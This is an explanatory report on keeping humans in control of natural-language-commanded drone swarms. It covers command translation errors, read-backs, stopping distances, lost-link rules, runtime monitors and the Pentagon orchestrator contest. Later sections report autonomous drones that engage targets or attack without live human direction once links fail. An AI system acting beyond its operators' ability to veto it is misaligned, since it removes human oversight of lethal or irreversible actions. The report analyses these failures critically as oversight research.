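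The software also has to fill in details of place and time. "Until six" could mean morning or evening, and "in ten minutes" could count from when the operator spoke or from when they approved the plan. In one of Krishnan and Ting's examples, an operator with two drones selected says "scout west until the river". The software finds the river on the map, places stops 200 metres apart, a distance the operator didn't specify, and produces six flight commands and two hover commands.

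Finally, the software reads the plan back to the operator, as a pilot repeats a controller's instruction. Like the map preview, the read-back has to include whatever the software filled in, because "Drone 3 will look at that boat" sounds right whichever boat the software picked. It is also safer for fixed code to assemble the read-back from the finished command, because a language model could write a summary that matches the operator's sentence more closely than the command.

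After the operator approves a command, the software should send that stored command instead of translating the sentence again. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out that identical inputs to a language model can produce different control outputs and different swarm behaviour. For the same reason, one successful test of an order doesn't show that the order will work the next time.

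### An order that passes every automatic check

That night, a rubber dinghy is beside the tanker at berth 4, and a mooring launch, a work boat that handles ropes, is at berth 6. The operator sees the dinghy in drone 2's video and says, "Drone three, have a look at that boat."

The recognition model scored the dinghy below its threshold, so the software's list of objects includes the launch but not the dinghy. The language model searches the list for a boat, finds only the launch, and writes a command to inspect berth 6.

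| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether the command has an action, a drone and a place | Passes |
| Drone's state | Whether drone 3 is flying and has enough charge | Passes |
| Hard limits | Whether berth 6 and a height of 60 metres are allowed | Passes |
| Confidence | Whether the model's score is above the limit | Passes, because the sentence was clear and only one boat was on the list |
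| Number of matches | Whether "that boat" fits more than one listed object | Passes, because the list is incomplete |
| Read-back | Whether the operator meant "drone 3 to the mooring launch at berth 6" | Fails, because the operator meant the dinghy at berth 4 |

The language model handled the sentence reasonably. The mistake came from the list it was given, which left out the dinghy. If the dinghy had been listed, the software would have found two matches and asked which one the operator meant.

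A high confidence score does not protect against this error. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned model's own confidence cannot replace an independent check, because the score has all the same blind spots as the model. Only the operator knows which boat was meant, so the check has to involve the operator. The read-back also has to name the berth or show a picture of the boat. If it gave only the drone and the action, the operator would probably approve it, and the dinghy would go unwatched even though the log showed a clear order, a valid command and a proper approval.

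### How often the translation goes wrong

*Dependable Voice Command* measured how accurately a system translated spoken orders into drone commands. The researchers generated artificial speech from 14 voice samples with 11 accents and passed it through a speech recogniser and a small language model, over 10,000 runs. They tested clean and noisy recordings and left the drone's name out of some orders, as a busy operator might. The better version of the system got both the action and the drone right in 70.5 per cent of clean recordings and 62.9 per cent of noisy ones. If errors were independent, it would interpret three clean orders in a row correctly about 35 per cent of the time.

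Most errors came from misidentifying which drone the order was for. In clean audio, the system chose the right action 91.5 per cent of the time but the right drone only 75.4 per cent. The speech recogniser wrote "too" for "two" and "read" for "red", and once transcribed "Drone four, zoom" as "Drone person". The researchers improved the results considerably by instructing the language model to allow for words that sound alike. Without those instructions, the system got both the drone and the action right in only 50.6 per cent of clean recordings.

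The instructions help the model guess that "Sophie" was probably "show feed", but the guess could be wrong if somebody in the control room is called Sophie. The system lowers its confidence score by at least 0.1 when it corrects the text, which makes a request for confirmation more likely. A port could also avoid some of these errors by giving its drones longer and more distinctive names than "two" and "four". In the experiment, the system recognised "altitude" almost perfectly even in noise, and "zoom" least accurately.

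The researchers also measured how often the system carried out a critical command, such as ABORT or LAND, that nobody had ordered. The goal was zero. Allowing for similar sounds cut the rate from 32.0 to 7.4 per cent in clean audio and from 41.4 to 15.3 per cent in noise. No human operators took part, so the experiment can't show how many of the remaining errors a person would have caught in a read-back.

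The system also confused "abort" with "suspend". "Suspend" makes a drone hover, while "abort" ends the mission and makes the drone return or land. An operator who says "stop what you're doing" could mean either. The researchers require confirmation for an abort even when the model is confident, but Ramos Silva and Burke's server skips confirmation in an emergency. For a drone above the tanker berth, a sensible compromise would be to hover immediately on any phrase that means "stop", and then ask the operator whether the drone should return.

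Operators who don't give orders in English may need a further translation. *CommandSwarm* (2026) tested this step in nine European languages. One speech model took about four seconds per command, and a drone at the port flies 60 metres in that time. The model scored 0.46 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the wording matches a reference translation. BLEU doesn't measure whether the drones would have done the right thing, since harmless clumsy wording can lower the score and a fluent translation can still name the wrong berth.

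*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) tested whole reconnaissance missions, each started by one plain-language instruction to several drones. The drones found the target incident in 95.7 per cent of 255 simulated missions. This figure is not comparable with the 70.5 per cent for spoken orders, because it measures whether a mission succeeded, not whether the model interpreted one sentence correctly. A drone can find a fire after a poor translation if its search area happens to include the fire. The researchers have yet to run their planned user study of planning time, workload and how well people detect errors.

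### How much freedom to give the model

The output format limits what a language model can do with an order. At the port, the model fills in a short record with fixed fields. In *CommandSwarm*, it writes a behaviour tree, a branching plan of conditions and actions that the robots follow. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, it generates program code. Each format lets the operator give more complicated orders than the one before it, but is also harder to check at a glance.

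*CommandSwarm* sorts invalid output into four kinds, all of which software can detect: text in the wrong format altogether, broken formatting, a tree with parts missing, and a tree that uses steps the robots don't have. A complete tree that sends the robots to the wrong place fits none of these categories, so a high rate of valid output is no evidence that the robots will do what the operator wanted.

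*Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026) describes a system that turns an order such as "send two drones to patrol the perimeter" into one of a small set of predefined tasks, with a place and any stated limits. The system then divides the work by simple rules that an operator can follow, such as giving each drone one part of an area. It avoids assumptions that the operator did not state, and summarises the planned actions before the drones carry them out. De Cubber and Doroftei acknowledge that the more freely an operator can speak, the more the software has to interpret and the less predictable it may become. Their paper is conceptual and includes no user tests, so it offers no evidence that operators read the summaries or find them useful.

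A stricter option is to limit how far one order can move a drone. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) treats each spoken order, gesture or button press as a request. In the paper's example settings, "go left" moves the drone at most one metre, and the drone must stay within five metres of a starting point. The software checks the path for terrain and other drones, and keeps checking during the flight. If the full movement would be unsafe, the software shortens it until it is safe or rejects it. The voice recogniser accepts only listed phrases, so "have a look at that boat" would do nothing.

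Nelson and colleagues' prototype stopped or limited movements when obstacles appeared in a simulation. They have yet to test it in the field, with wind, GPS errors and radio delays. Shortening a movement is reasonable when the difference is half a metre. But shortening a 900-metre trip across the port could leave drone 3 hovering over a yacht, so the operator would need to see the shortened route before approving it.

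Krishnan and Ting give the model more freedom and add more checks on its work. The operator first confirms the interpretation of the words, then the object in the picture if the order mentions one, and each drone's final position if the order involves several drones. If drone 3 goes to the wrong boat, the operator can see whether the software misread the sentence or marked the wrong object. This should make errors easier to trace, but one order can require up to three confirmations. Krishnan and Ting describe their design as a proposal and report no results from a working system.

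The design also makes an exception for a hover or a short move by a single drone, which may go ahead after one second unless the operator cancels it. For these commands the operator is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", able to stop an action but not required to approve it, and has very little time to notice that the software picked the wrong drone.

Grosvenor and colleagues limit the model's authority instead. In GURU, a language model translates what people want and helps them review evidence, but "makes no consequential decision". They have tested one application, controlling large teams of aircraft, only in simulation. Each aircraft received a ready-made goal and a label for its course, such as "left flank", so the experiment tested what happens after an order has been translated.

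It showed that a correctly translated order can still end badly. Between two stages of training, the share of simulated missions that succeeded rose from 56.1 to 69.5 per cent, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. Fixed rules controlled which courses the team could take, while the planner weighed the distance between aircraft against other factors. Grosvenor and colleagues say that this distance needs to be a hard limit with its own check. Keeping the language model out of decisions doesn't help if the planner accepts a higher risk of collision to improve the chance of success.

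### The Pentagon's orchestrator contest

The Pentagon's $100 million Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge is the largest known attempt to put plain-language control into use. The Defense Innovation Unit opened it on 13 January 2026 with the U.S. Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation for autonomous weapons and vehicles. Companies had until 25 January to apply and, according to Breaking Defense, had to be ready to start testing within ten days of learning they had been selected.

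The contest is a series of increasingly difficult "sprints", and a company must complete each one to enter the next. Successful companies can move straight to further contracts. *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes five phases, which begin with software alone and move on to real vehicles. Later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

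Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to state in plain language the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want, without clicking through menus. He also said the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". A read-back alone can't provide this, because it shows what the software is about to order but not the reasons or what happens afterwards.

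The same announcement calls for greater speed, "to overwhelm our adversaries", and the two aims can conflict because each question about an unclear order helps preserve the commander's meaning but takes time. Sometimes the software can't ask at all. The guidance for bidders requires the orchestrator to keep working when the radio link comes and goes, and Breaking Defense notes that it should adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions. If an order contains the word "threat" and the link fails, the software will have to interpret that word by itself, so any question about its meaning has to be asked before the vehicles leave.

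On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the evaluation looked at whether operators could task, manage and understand different kinds of vehicles. ExecutiveGov reported that it included live tests and considered the operator's workload. The contest was planned to last about six months but was still unfinished ten months after its launch. The results have not been released, so there are no public figures for how often the competing systems misinterpret orders or how well their operators meet Donovan's condition.

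### What the companies agreed to build

Several leading AI companies took part in the contest or tried to, with different limits on their roles. Much of what is known comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

In a US drone swarm trial, OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). It would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. The Pentagon selected two defence company bids that named OpenAI as a partner, one of them led by Applied Intuition, a maker of autonomous vehicles.

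SpaceX and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, submitted a successful bid with a wider role. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that they were working together on the entire project. It adds that several defence officials were concerned about generative AI in weapons and thought it important to limit such models to translating commands. OpenAI's reported role fits that limit.

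Anthropic also applied, during a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to NDTV, it proposed using its model Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet of drones, without using AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. A person familiar with the proposal said Anthropic did not think it breached the company's own limits, because a human could still monitor the system and stop it. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not determine why.

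Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a longer version of the story, gives Google's official reason as a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson said the company preferred projects where its models were most effective. The timing suggests that ethics played a part but doesn't prove that Google refused the work on principle.

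### Does a translator take part in the decision?

OpenAI's reported limit matters most if translating an order is separate from deciding what to do, and there is a reasonable case that it is. An interpreter at a peace conference does not become a party to the treaty. Similarly, the commander chooses the goal, the model turns it into a command, and other software checks the command before anything moves. If the operator says, "Drone three, fly to waypoint seven at sixty metres", any competent translator will produce the same command. A different command would be a mistake, and comparing it with the original sentence would reveal the error.

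Most orders leave more open than this. Even "left", which UAS Vision gives as an example of a voice command for the contest, could mean the operator's left, the vehicle's left or the left side of the map. Nelson and colleagues chose the meaning in advance. Their drone faces the operator and uses the operator's point of view, so it moves to its own left when told to "go right". Anyone can read that rule and object to it. A language model without such a rule may decide the meaning anew with each order.

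If two competent translators could give defensible translations of the same order that make the vehicles act differently, then the translation settles part of the decision. This can happen with the sample order for the Pentagon's orchestrator, which is to hold position unless a threat crosses a named line. One translator might count every unidentified boat as a threat, and another only boats that a person has marked as hostile. When a fishing boat with no radio crosses the line, the first translator's fleet moves and the second's stays where it is. Both translations fit the order, and the choice between them changes what the fleet does even if the translator has no access to weapons.

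Human staff officers interpret vague orders all the time, and nobody concludes that their commander has lost control. Using a language model to translate orders is different, because staff officers take part in decisions. They can ask what the commander meant, and they have to answer for how they interpreted the order. Designers can build a model to request clarification too, but someone else has to answer for the result.

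Designers can limit how much a translating model interprets. The model can leave "threat" blank and return a question, or it can insert a definition that the commander approved before the mission. The read-back can also show the definition's effect, for instance by highlighting every boat on the map that would count as a threat. A commander who sees the fishing boat highlighted can correct the definition while the vehicles are still waiting. A company's promise that its model "only translates" mainly describes the model's place in the system unless it comes with a list of the words the model may interpret and a rule that a person sees each interpretation before it takes effect.

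Anthropic's proposal went beyond translation, because coordinating a fleet includes deciding which vehicle goes where. The reported argument for it also relied on a person being able to watch the system and stop it. That puts the human on the loop, and the strength of the argument depends on how likely the person is to notice a problem and get an order through in time.

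## How does a person watch and stop vehicles that are already acting?

Suppose the operator has approved drone 3's trip to berth 4, and a crane begins to swing its arm across the route while the drone is in the air. The approval gate no longer helps, so the operator has to notice the crane, choose a response and get an order to the drone while it keeps flying at 15 metres a second.

### From telemetry to a confirmed stop

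The operator monitors drone 3 through telemetry, the reports a vehicle sends about its position, height, speed, battery and current task. The software uses these reports to place a symbol on a map. The symbol marks where the drone was when it sent the report, so the screen should also show how old each position is. Similarly, a drone in Nelson and colleagues' system rejects a requested movement if its latest information about nearby drones is too old.

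The map has to show where the drone is going next as well as where it is, so that the operator can see that its route crosses the path of the crane's arm. Showing the next waypoint can also reveal faults that don't affect ordinary readings. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in the PX4 autopilot that can appear if someone changes the altitude of the home position during a flight. The drone keeps flying to the old target height but checks its arrival against the new one, so it never registers that it has arrived and may circle the spot indefinitely. Its speed and height would look normal on the port's screen, but the operator could notice the fault because the next waypoint would stay the same for several minutes.

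With four drones in the air, the software also has to direct the operator's attention. A useful alert shows the drone, the problem and the time left, such as "drone 3, crane across route in 12 seconds", with the possible orders beside it. The alert helps only if the operator notices it, which is hard to ensure.

The usual orders are "hold", "return" and "abort". "Hold" is the best first choice here because "return" would keep the drone moving, perhaps past the same crane.

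The drone should then confirm that it has stopped, not only that it has accepted the order. Liang and colleagues found that PX4 occasionally fails to pause a mission when ordered to, because two parts of its software do not properly synchronise their records of the vehicle's status. The port's screen should therefore show "holding" only when the drone's reported speed has dropped to almost zero, and should warn the operator if that takes longer than expected.

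Open-source autopilots have other bugs like this. Liang and colleagues confirmed 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, the other main open-source autopilot. They used AI agents to read the code, suggest possible faults and test them in a simulator, then checked the results by hand. Such flaws often don't crash the software, so the drone can keep sending normal-looking telemetry while it does the wrong thing.

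### How far the drone flies before it stops

The distance between the first sign of trouble and a standstill depends on the drone's speed *v*, the total delay *t* and the braking rate *a*:

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

For drone 3, assume that radio and software delays take half a second in each direction, that the operator needs three seconds to react, and that the drone brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

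| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The report reaches the screen | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |
| The operator notices, decides and presses "hold" | 3 s | 45 m |
| The order reaches the drone | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |
| The drone brakes to a standstill | 5 s | 37.5 m |
| Total | 9 s | 97.5 m |

The drone covers 60 metres before it begins to respond. The calculation assumes that the operator is already looking at drone 3, that the first order gets through, and that no wind pushes the drone forwards.

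Reducing a drone's speed shortens its stopping distance by a larger factor, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With the same delays and brakes, drone 3 would stop within about 24 metres at 5 metres a second, which is a quarter of the earlier distance at a third of the speed. A speed limit near cranes and people is therefore an easy way to give the operator more control.

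Drone 3 takes a minute to travel the 900 metres to the berth. If the harbour master closes the berth during the first 53 seconds, the operator can still stop the drone before it gets there. If the closure comes later, the drone will enter the closed area even if the operator reacts as quickly as the table assumes.

Other actions become irreversible almost as soon as they begin. An operator cannot recall a parcel that a drone has dropped, and a photograph, a swerve, a radio transmission and the last seconds of an attack drone's dive are over before an order could stop them. An action belongs in this group if it becomes irreversible before an order can take effect. The operator then has to control it beforehand, through approval or through limits on what the drone may do.

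### What happens when no order arrives

Some faults leave no time for a person to respond, even if the radio works perfectly. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 10-kilogram drone with six rotors would tip beyond recovery within 80 to 150 milliseconds of a severe motor fault, so they aim for a response within 100 milliseconds. An operator who needs three seconds to respond would take 30 times as long as that target.

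The radio can also fail. To detect this, the control station sends a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals, and the drone restarts a timer each time one arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, the drone treats the link as lost. In Giacomossi and colleagues' design, the drone also treats the link as lost when the signal is too weak compared with the background noise, and it then returns to base.

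The limit is a compromise. A two-second limit might send drone 3 home whenever it passed behind a stack of containers, but with a thirty-second limit it could fly 450 metres while nobody could stop it.

A heartbeat shows only that its sender is running and that the message got through. Giacomossi and colleagues' drones monitor heartbeats from the swarm's own network, and two drones might still exchange these after both had lost contact with the control room. Even a heartbeat from the operator's console would continue if the operator fell asleep. A port that wants to know whether anyone is in charge has to check separately, for instance by asking the operator to press a key every few minutes.

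Once the link is lost, the drone follows a rule that someone chose before the flight. The table shows the four usual choices.

| Lost-link rule | When it suits the port | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The break is short and the air around the drone is clear | The drone waits behind the obstacle that blocks the signal until its battery is empty |
| Return | The way home is clear and navigation works | The route crosses a crane, or several drones arrive at once |
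| Land | Navigation is failing and the ground below is empty | The drone comes down on water, a road or a tanker |
| Continue | The rest of the route is fixed and harmless | The reason for the flight disappears and nobody can call it off |

Most drones return or hover when they lose their link, according to *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025). Hovering can fail, as in the survey's example of a drone that loses its link behind a tall building, hovers there until its battery runs out, and crashes. The port could borrow an idea from Nelson and colleagues, whose drone can go back to a recorded "anchor" position after an interruption. A drone that lost its link could retrace its route to the last point with good reception.

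Ramos Silva and Burke tested the "continue" option by shutting down the program commanding a drone in the middle of a survey. No commanding program was connected to their server for 243 seconds, but the drone continued its mission and passed four more planned points. A new program then took over the mission when it was 96 per cent complete. The server kept running, so the test covered the loss of the commander but not of the radio link. It shows that a fixed plan can survive such a gap, although no commander could have changed the plan during those four minutes.

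A fault in the control room's antenna would cut off all four drones at once. The computer that normally keeps them apart could no longer reach them, so each drone needs its own height for the flight home and its own landing spot.

### Why stopping is not safe for every vehicle

The port's drones can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft such as the Reaper has to keep moving to stay in the air. For it, "hold" means flying in circles, which takes a lot of room. A boat that stops its engine drifts with the wind and current and may hit the quay. A ground robot can usually stop safely where it is, unless it is somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

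Vehicles that work together are also harder to stop safely. In the experiment by Agarwal, Alonso-Mora and Sun, three drones carried one load on cables. If one drone had braked alone, the load would have swung and pulled on the other two, so a safe stop has to involve all three.

A "stop everything" button for a mixed fleet can't send the same command to every vehicle. The software has to put each one into the safest state available to it. For example, one aircraft might hover, another might circle, and a boat might move slowly into open water. The safest state also depends on location, since a drone above a fire should leave before it hovers. The button should also show what each vehicle will do, or the operator may press it expecting them all to stop moving.

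### Geofences and runtime assurance

A geofence can stop a drone without the operator. The drone compares its position with a boundary stored on board, so the check still works if the radio fails. At 15 metres a second, drone 3 has to start braking at least 37.5 metres before the boundary, plus a margin for wind and for errors in its estimated position.

Boundaries can also change during a flight. Shield AI (2026), an American defence company, reported that its flight software, Hivemind, had rerouted a drone in real time when people altered the geofenced areas. But the drone has to receive the new boundary. If the port closes the airspace over berth 4 just after drone 3 loses its link, the drone will still have the old map. A drone that has lost satellite navigation may also miscalculate which side of the boundary it is on.

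The autopilot that enforces a geofence can contain errors. Liang and colleagues found flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot whose effects include flights into restricted zones. This is a reason to put the last check in a separate and much simpler program.

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. A well-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor and colleagues trace to work from 2001. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a module that switches between them. The capable controller normally flies the vehicle, and the module switches to the simple one when the vehicle approaches the edge of its safe range.

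At the port, the capable controller might be an AI planner that finds a quick route between two cranes. The module would keep calculating whether drone 3 could still stop before hitting anything. If the margin became too small, the simple controller would make the drone brake and hover, whatever the planner proposed. The switch has to happen while the drone still has room to brake, so the module must act on a prediction instead of waiting for the drone to cross the limit.

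Giacomossi and colleagues extend the idea to swarms. Their safety monitor runs on separate hardware, so a crash of the swarm software shouldn't disable it. It rates each drone's navigation, propulsion and communication as "nominal", "degraded" or "failed". It limits a drone's speed if a motor stops responding correctly, and makes the drone land if satellite navigation becomes too inaccurate. It also sends the ratings to the other drones, which take over tasks that the damaged one can no longer do.

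The design target is fewer than one uncontrolled crash in ten million flight hours. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate that, to meet it, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.91 per cent of the faults that endanger the flight. They have not yet built the hardware, formally verified the monitor's software or tested the system in flight.

Even a perfect monitor protects only against dangers that somebody wrote into its rules. It could keep drone 3 away from the cranes but still let it fly to the wrong boat. The operator also needs to see when the simple controller has taken over. Otherwise they might repeat an order without understanding why the drone doesn't move.

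### Displays for a whole fleet

The operator of a fleet has to switch between an overview of all the vehicles and a close look at one of them. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) puts both in the same space. A mixed-reality headset shows the operator a three-dimensional model of the city on a virtual table, with miniature drones flying around the buildings. A flat map and a list of each drone's status and alerts float next to the model. Sounds signal warnings, landings and drones starting to return home. The operator can take manual control of one drone at a time while the others carry on by themselves, and can end the mission by recalling all of them.

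An early version zoomed in on any drone the operator selected and then followed it. This made taking control faster, but pilots said they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the final version moves the view more gently.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used the system to inspect five simulated buildings with 532 inspection points. Each pilot flew three seven-minute sessions, one each with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. They had to cover as many points as possible while dealing with collision warnings and GPS losses. Three times in each session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more would probably stop within the next minute.

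| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (1 is perfect) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (1 is perfect) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mental workload (10 is the highest) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots' knowledge of the individual drones fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones, while their picture of the mission hardly changed. For oversight, this is more worrying than losing track of the mission, because a person has to know which drone is in trouble before they can stop it. A manager who looked only at output would have missed the problem, because the total number of inspected points rose with the number of drones. Multiplying the average per drone by the number of drones gives about 198 points for 5 drones, 382 for 10 and 482 for 15.

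Points per drone fell from 38.2 to 32.1 with 15 drones, but part of that drop may be because too few points were available. There were only 532, so if each counted once, 15 drones could not have averaged more than 35.5 even with perfect supervision.

With 5 drones, the pilots adjusted routes to speed up the inspection, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone until an alert appeared. One pilot was comfortable with 5, thought 10 would be "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. Xu and colleagues used the simulation timings to estimate an upper limit of 10.6 drones per person, but they consider 5 to 10 more realistic.

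These figures are rough because the study had six participants, with large differences between them. It also didn't test a second interface, so it can't show whether the virtual table works better than an ordinary screen. The simulation left out radio delays, which increase every drone's stopping distance.

Touch can also keep an operator informed. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, had 20 participants steer a group of simulated drones with a handle. The drones' software tracks a number that stays above zero only while every drone is connected to every other, either directly or through other drones. The software steers the drones to keep the group connected, and the operator feels these corrections as a force on the handle.

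The benefit of the force depended on what participants steered. When they flew one leading drone that the rest followed, the force made them significantly faster. When they pulled several drones along with a virtual point, it made no significant difference to their time, though they felt more effective. When they moved the group as a whole, they explored a larger area and found the control more intuitive. These results are encouraging for someone who is steering, but the port's operator mostly watches, and Bernard didn't test whether the handle would help a person notice a drone that needs stopping.

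### When someone jams the radio

Each of these displays depends on a working link. In Giacomossi and colleagues' plan for civil search and rescue, the control link should be lost less than once in 100,000 hours, but in a war the enemy tries to cut it every day.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, intended its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) to let a group of drones keep sharing information and adapting its plan after losing contact. Previously, a drone that lost contact would fall back on its last programmed mission (DARPA, 2019).

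DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes tests in the Arizona desert in which a human commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft and supervised them at first. When communications failed, the aircraft kept to the plan's intent "without live human direction". They searched for and engaged simulated targets, including some that appeared only after the mission had begun. The commander, who had approved the mission, could not have approved those particular targets.

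The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones in four runs. The aircraft completed their objectives even without communications and GPS. The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. DARPA's announcements give no error rates, so they don't show how often the aircraft would have done something the commander would have stopped.

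Hivemind is a more recent example. *Autonomous flight of DT25 target drone conducted by Shield AI, Airbus* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Hivemind made a target drone follow a live aircraft over Norway in September 2025, in both good and degraded conditions. In a test in Oklahoma, it flew several Hornet drones as a team without direct human control of each one. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* notes that another aircraft served as a radio relay, a way to protect the link rather than operate without it.

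In July 2026, the defence manufacturer L3Harris announced a flight test in which drones running Hivemind responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention (L3Harris, 2026). According to Unmanned Airspace's *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first DiSCO flight test*, the software also automatically sent subsequent aircraft through a safer zone.

The makers leave some decisions with the operator. In a test of a complete strike mission in Spain, which Shield AI (2026) announced in June, the Hornet navigated by itself at low altitude but began its final dive only on the operator's command. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* adds that operators stayed on the loop throughout the flights. It also states that Hivemind is flying attack drones in Ukraine "without GPS and communications". Operators can't veto anything without communications, so they don't have the control over those flights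 that they had in the tests. Neither account describes a run in which the link failed before the command to dive.

Flying drones without a live link has become fairly common in Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The journal also discusses a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones cut their own link, searched for targets and attacked with no human input in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine, thought such technology still fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. There is much stronger evidence that drones can fly without contact than that they can make good decisions without it.

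### End the mission or set its limits in advance

A cautious port could make every drone end its mission when it loses contact. The rule is easy to explain and test, and the operator knows roughly where a missing drone should be. It also keeps a drone from starting a new task while nobody can stop it. But the rule lets anyone with a jammer send the drones home. A thief could block drone 3's signal to get it away from the tanker berth, and an enemy could cancel an army's missions the same way.

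Operators can instead authorise limited behaviour before contact is lost. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) describes a September 2026 U.S. Navy test of a planning tool that suits this approach. Staff wrote a plan that specified what an MQ-20 Avenger drone should do and when, sent it to the aircraft, and watched the drone carry it out. They could follow this flight, but with a plan of this kind they would also know what to expect if the screen went blank.

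Limits set in advance can leave a great deal for the software to decide. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by people to determine where to look but chose its own target.

A drone that has lost contact can only follow limits it can check by itself. It can check the time, its battery level and, if navigation works, its position. It can't check in the same way whether something is a "threat". The instructions also have to cover the loss of navigation, since whoever jams the radio may well jam GPS too.

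The port could combine the two approaches. A drone that loses contact might finish its current stretch of fence at its usual height, for no more than five minutes, and then fly home by its own route. It would not start a trip to a berth or fly over the passenger terminal. A thief with a jammer would then gain much less, and the operator would still know what the missing drone was allowed to do.

An operator normally has most of a minute to halt a 900-metre flight. If the link fails, the operator can no longer stop it, just as they cannot undo a photograph. The port should therefore consider whether it would have approved each action on the drone's list knowing that the action could not be stopped.

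## How many vehicles can one person control?

The port's operator looks after four drones. The port authority will eventually ask whether the same person could manage eight or twenty. The answer depends on how often each drone needs the operator, how long the operator spends on it each time, and which decisions the operator makes. Published figures range from one vehicle to more than 200, largely because they are for different jobs.

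### Neglect time and interaction time

Since the early 2000s, researchers have estimated fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control, with much the same formula, which uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a vehicle alone before it needs attention again. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used neglect time as their measure of a robot's autonomy.

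Suppose that a drone at the port can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time, perhaps to choose its next stretch of fence. The whole cycle takes 140 seconds. The operator can fit seven 20-second visits into that time, so one person can serve seven drones. With *NT* for neglect time and *IT* for interaction time:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

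The extra 1 is the drone the operator is dealing with while the other six fly on their own. The port could raise the number to 13 by doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds, which requires better autonomy, or by halving the interaction time to 10 seconds, which may require only a better screen.

Neglect time depends partly on policy. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, instead uses "activity time", which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. A drone might patrol for ten minutes without a new command, but if port policy requires someone to check on it every minute while it is near the passenger terminal, the operator can neglect it for only a minute.

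The formula also assumes that the vehicles work independently, so the operator can deal with them one at a time. It doesn't fit three drones carrying one load on cables, because an order to one immediately affects the others.

### Time lost to waiting

Seven is an optimistic answer, because it assumes that the drones need attention in a neat sequence and that the operator notices each one at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped both assumptions. A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't realised that anything is wrong. They add both delays together as waiting time, *WT*:

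fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each of the port's drones waits 20 seconds per cycle, the result drops from seven to 120 / 40 + 1 = 4.

The formula allows fewer vehicles than a count of the operator's time alone would, because it also includes the time a drone waits unnoticed. Cummings and Mitchell include this wait because the vehicle performs below standard until someone attends to it. They intend the result as an upper limit, not a forecast. The formula is hard to apply in practice because waiting time depends on the size of the fleet. A port that measured a wait of 20 seconds with four drones couldn't use the same figure for eight.

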